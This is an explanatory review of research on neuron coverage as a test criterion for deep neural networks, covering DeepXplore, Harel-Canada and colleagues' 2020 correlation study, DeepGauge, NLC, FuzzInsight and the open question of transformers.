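DeepXplore's results for PDF malware detectors show that tests can cover every neuron without exercising every rule, and so miss many faults. Pei and colleagues report that the ordinary test set already covered 100% of the neurons, yet DeepXplore found 1,103, 789 and 1,253 disagreements for the three detectors, from 2,000 seeds each.

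Coverage has the same limitation in conventional software, since a line of code may fail only for certain values. Low coverage can still be a useful warning there, and perhaps in neural networks too.

### What DeepXplore's experiments found

For the same number of images, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than images picked at random from the test set, and 33.2% more than adversarial images. The search therefore raises coverage as intended, but these results don't show that the extra coverage exposes more faults.

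The comparison with adversarial images casts some doubt on the third claim. An adversarial search selects images that make a network fail, yet these images covered only about 1% more neurons than random ones. A test set can evidently expose many errors without covering unusually many neurons.

Pei and colleagues tested the neuron term by running DeepXplore on handwritten digits with λ2 = 0, which switches the term off, and with λ2 = 1. They did this three times with 2,000 seeds. Distance here is the average sum of absolute pixel changes from the seed.

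| | Coverage, term off | Coverage, term on | Distance, off | Distance, on | Disagreements, off | Disagreements, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 237.9 | 283.3 | 871 | 776 |
| Run 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 194.6 | 253.2 | 789 | 680 |
| Run 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 170.8 | 182.7 | 734 | 658 |

The neuron term reduced the number of disagreements in every run, by 12% overall. Pei and colleagues argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny changes to the same image can produce many disagreements from one underlying fault. They say the term makes the tests more diverse, and cite the larger distances as evidence.

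The objection to counting disagreements is fair, but the distance between each generated image and its seed is weak evidence of diversity, because it doesn't compare the generated images with each other. Judging from how the lighting rule works, the distances under that rule largely reflect the shift in brightness. Two identical images, both brightened by 0.36, would score higher than two different images brightened by 0.2 and 0.3.

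Pei and colleagues found fewer disagreements with the neuron term (776) than without it (871). To support their argument, they would need to show that the 776 came from more underlying faults than the 871. They did not count underlying faults, so the experiment does not show whether the neuron term found more of them.

They also report two practical uses for the generated images. In one experiment, they added 100 of them to the training data of three digit classifiers, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The classifiers listed in their main table were already at least 98.3% accurate on ordinary digits, so they could gain at most 1.7 percentage points. The larger improvements must therefore have been measured from a lower starting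 accuracy or on other test images.

In the second experiment, they relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s and trained a network on the result. They then used DeepXplore to search for images that a clean network classified as 9 and the corrupted one classified as 1. By finding the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. This is good evidence that generated images can be used to find the cause of a fault, although the method required a clean network for comparison.

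Neither experiment compared results with and without the neuron term, so the benefits may come entirely from the search for disagreement.

### Harel-Canada and colleagues' 2,095 test sets

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2020. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. Some of the networks classified digits or small photographs, and others steered a car. They made the images with two standard adversarial attacks, adding a regulariser, a term that penalises uneven activations among the neurons in a layer.

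Evening out the activations can raise coverage because testers scale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a layer with outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 10, only the last neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.5. If the outputs become 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, their scaled values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so two neurons exceed the threshold and coverage doubles, even though the strongest neuron has lost most of its activation. In practice, the regulariser raised coverage by an average of 17% over its original value at a threshold of 0.2, but for one driving network at a threshold of 0.75, average coverage fell by 16%.

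The team then asked whether test sets with higher coverage had three desirable properties:

- **Defect detection:** the share of images that the network got wrong.
- **Naturalness:** how realistic the images were according to two automated scores, one of which was FID.
- **Output balance:** how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. The score is 1 if it gives every answer equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one.

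They looked at 64 correlations for each property, across combinations of network, attack and threshold (and score, for naturalness). They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found practically no relationship, on average, between coverage and defect detection at thresholds above 0, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.09. This is weaker than the claim in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. The results for individual networks vary a lot. For ResNet56, the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.59 with both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. For a ten-layer digit classifier at 0.2, it was 0.76 with one attack and −0.16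 with the other. A tester with a new network therefore couldn't tell in advance whether higher coverage would go with more errors.

The effect of the regulariser's weight is clearer. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average when the weight was 0, 53% when it was 1, and 35% when it was 100,000. Raising the weight probably caused this decline, because Harel-Canada and colleagues set it themselves, although they stress that their findings are correlational. Success probably fell because a search with two goals makes less progress on each, which would also explain why DeepXplore's neuron term reduced the number of disagreements.

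In one experiment, raising neuron coverage made errors less varied, though a tester might accept fewer errors in exchange for more variety. The researchers altered 300 digits, 30 from each class, to raise coverage by about 40%. The classifier then classified 45% of them as 8s. Ordinary 8s tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so the search could raise coverage by making the network treat other digits as 8s. Pei and colleagues added the neuron term to avoid repeatedly finding the same kind of error.

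### Objections to the 2020 study

Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a successful adversarial attack as a detected defect, and their attacks favoured small pixel changes over realistic transformations. A network's weakness to small pixel changes may have little to do with how it handles dusk or a dirty lens, so coverage could help find faults under realistic conditions even if it is useless for finding adversarial ones.

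The regulariser also differs from DeepXplore, which tries to raise one idle neuron at a time. And the test sets differed in attack strength. A stronger attack produces more errors and may change coverage, which makes the correlations harder to interpret.

The researchers partly answered these objections by repeating the analysis on digits and road images generated with the public code for DeepXplore and DeepTest. For DeepXplore, no correlation was strong enough to support using coverage for any of the three properties. For DeepTest, only one was, for output balance at a threshold of 0.5. However, many of the altered road scenes had turned completely white, and no one can choose a steering angle from a white image. The result is a good reason to distrust these tools as they stand, but it doesn't show whether raising activations would help a search that kept its changes within realistic limits.

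*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) suggests why these tools find thousands of errors if coverage contributes so little. Coverage criteria divide the possible inputs into small regions according to which neurons respond and how strongly. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A search that tries to make a network fail can therefore succeed in almost any region, and people credit the coverage target with errors that the adversarial part of the search found. This fits DeepXplore's results, which include 871 disagreements in the first run with the neuron term switched off.

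### Newer coverage criteria

Later researchers tried to fix neuron coverage by measuring activations in more detail. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, includes k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k equal sections. A test set has to reach every section for full coverage. If a neuron's training range is 0 to 3 and k = 3, tests with activations of 0.4 and 2.5 cover two of the three sections. A related criterion, neuron boundary coverage, counts activations outside the training range, such as 3.4.

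These criteria help a little with neurons that respond to unrelated things. If a cat raises a neuron's activation to 2.5 and a car raises it to 0.4, k-multisection coverage can distinguish the two. It can't if both produce the same activation, and it still measures each neuron separately.

DeepGauge's evidence has other weaknesses. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, the study added adversarial images to a test set and found that coverage tended to rise. But adding images of any kind can't lower this sort of coverage. The result also shows only that error-revealing images can raise coverage, not whether raising coverage reveals errors, which is what a tester needs to know.

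Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, measures whole layers instead of single neurons, which addresses the complaint that single-neuron criteria ignore how neurons work together. It uses the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how much each neuron's activation varies and how the activations vary together. The paper that introduced NLC also proposed eight requirements for a good criterion and reported strong results.

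*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review from 2026, finds that NLC breaks two basic rules: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. A measure of spread, such as variance, can break either. If two tests give a neuron activations of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25, and adding a third test with an activation of 0.5 lowers it to 0.17. A tool can avoid this by keeping only tests that raise the variance, but then the order matters. The variance ends at 0.25 if the activations arrive in the order 0, 1, 0.5, because the tool rejects the last test, and at 0.17 if they arrive in the order 0, 0.5, 1, because it keeps all three.

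The review also questions how the NLC study decided which test sets were better. The whole field has this problem, because a study can only show that a criterion identifies good test sets if it has another way to recognise them. Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey of 89 papers found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria. Among studies that generate test inputs, it lists 36 that report how many error-revealing inputs they produced, but only eight that examine the effect of coverage guidance itself. The survey concludes that this effect "remains insufficiently explored".

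Mutation testing offers a more direct standard. The tester deliberately damages copies of a network and measures how many a test set exposes. Vekariya and colleagues describe a 2026 tool, DL-MSGen, that uses this score instead of coverage to guide test generation. Creating and running many damaged networks takes a lot of computation, and a network's real faults may not resemble the artificial ones.

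### What FuzzInsight found

*FuzzInsight* compares seven coverage criteria as guides for fuzzing. Vekariya and colleagues tested each criterion on four datasets with three ways of choosing the next image to change, giving 84 configurations. Three of the criteria use the activations of individual neurons. The other four use only a latent representation, here the output of the network's last layer. The simplest of these four, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), measures how far an image's representation is from the average for its class.

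The table shows the neuron coverage of the resulting misclassified images with four of the criteria, and the average running time. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. MDSC also measures distance from a class average, but accounts for how widely the class normally varies in each direction.

| Criterion guiding the search | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | Average time |
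|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 74.6% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 18.6 hours |
| k-multisection | 75.8% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 63.7% | 52.5 hours |
| MDSC | 76.7% | 76.3% | 82.3% | 62.4% | 2.5 hours |
| LSCD | 75.8% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 66.2% | 2.1 hours |

The search guided by neuron coverage did poorly even at raising neuron coverage, coming last or second to last of the seven searches on all four datasets. This may be because it runs out of new neurons to activate and then keeps few images for further changes. LSCD keeps an altered image whenever it is further from the class average than the image it came from, so its search can continue for much longer.

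Vekariya and colleagues also retrained each network on the misclassified images and tested it on images found with other criteria. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and the choice of criterion made little difference. How the tool chose images to change mattered much more. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by an average of 84 percentage points when the tool limited how often it changed images from the same seed. The gain was 60 points smaller when it used the method from an earlier tool, TensorFuzz, which drew on only about 10% of the seeds. A tester who wants varied errors may therefore do better to use more seeds than to look for a better coverage criterion.

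All 84 configurations used some form of coverage guidance, so the study didn't test whether guidance is better than none. The seven criteria were very different but gave similar results, which would happen if guidance contributed little, but also if all seven helped equally. The study produced more than 1.5 million misclassified images, and Vekariya and colleagues left sorting them into distinct faults to future work.

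The criterion mattered more in Xie and colleagues' earlier tests of DeepHunter, which found no errors on ResNet-20 when guided by neuron coverage and thousands when guided by other measures. The two tools' results may differ because of DeepHunter's pixel check, which FuzzInsight dropped. When each change is tightly limited, a tool may need several rounds to cause an error, and the coverage criterion determines which images get another round.

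### Transformer models

DeepXplore, FuzzInsight, and Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test any transformers, the type of network used in large language models and many recent image classifiers. The "spatial transformer networks" in FuzzInsight are convolutional networks with an added part that corrects the position and angle of the object in the image.

Vekariya and colleagues expect their approach to transfer to language models because a tester can measure activations in any network, but that does not show that raising them would find more faults. Transformers pass information between parts of the input through attention, which computes new weights for every input. Two inputs could therefore activate the same neurons but combine information from different places, and neuron coverage would not distinguish them. A tester would first have to check whether neuron coverage helps find faults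 in transformers, ideally by running the same search with and without the neuron term and counting the distinct faults each run finds.
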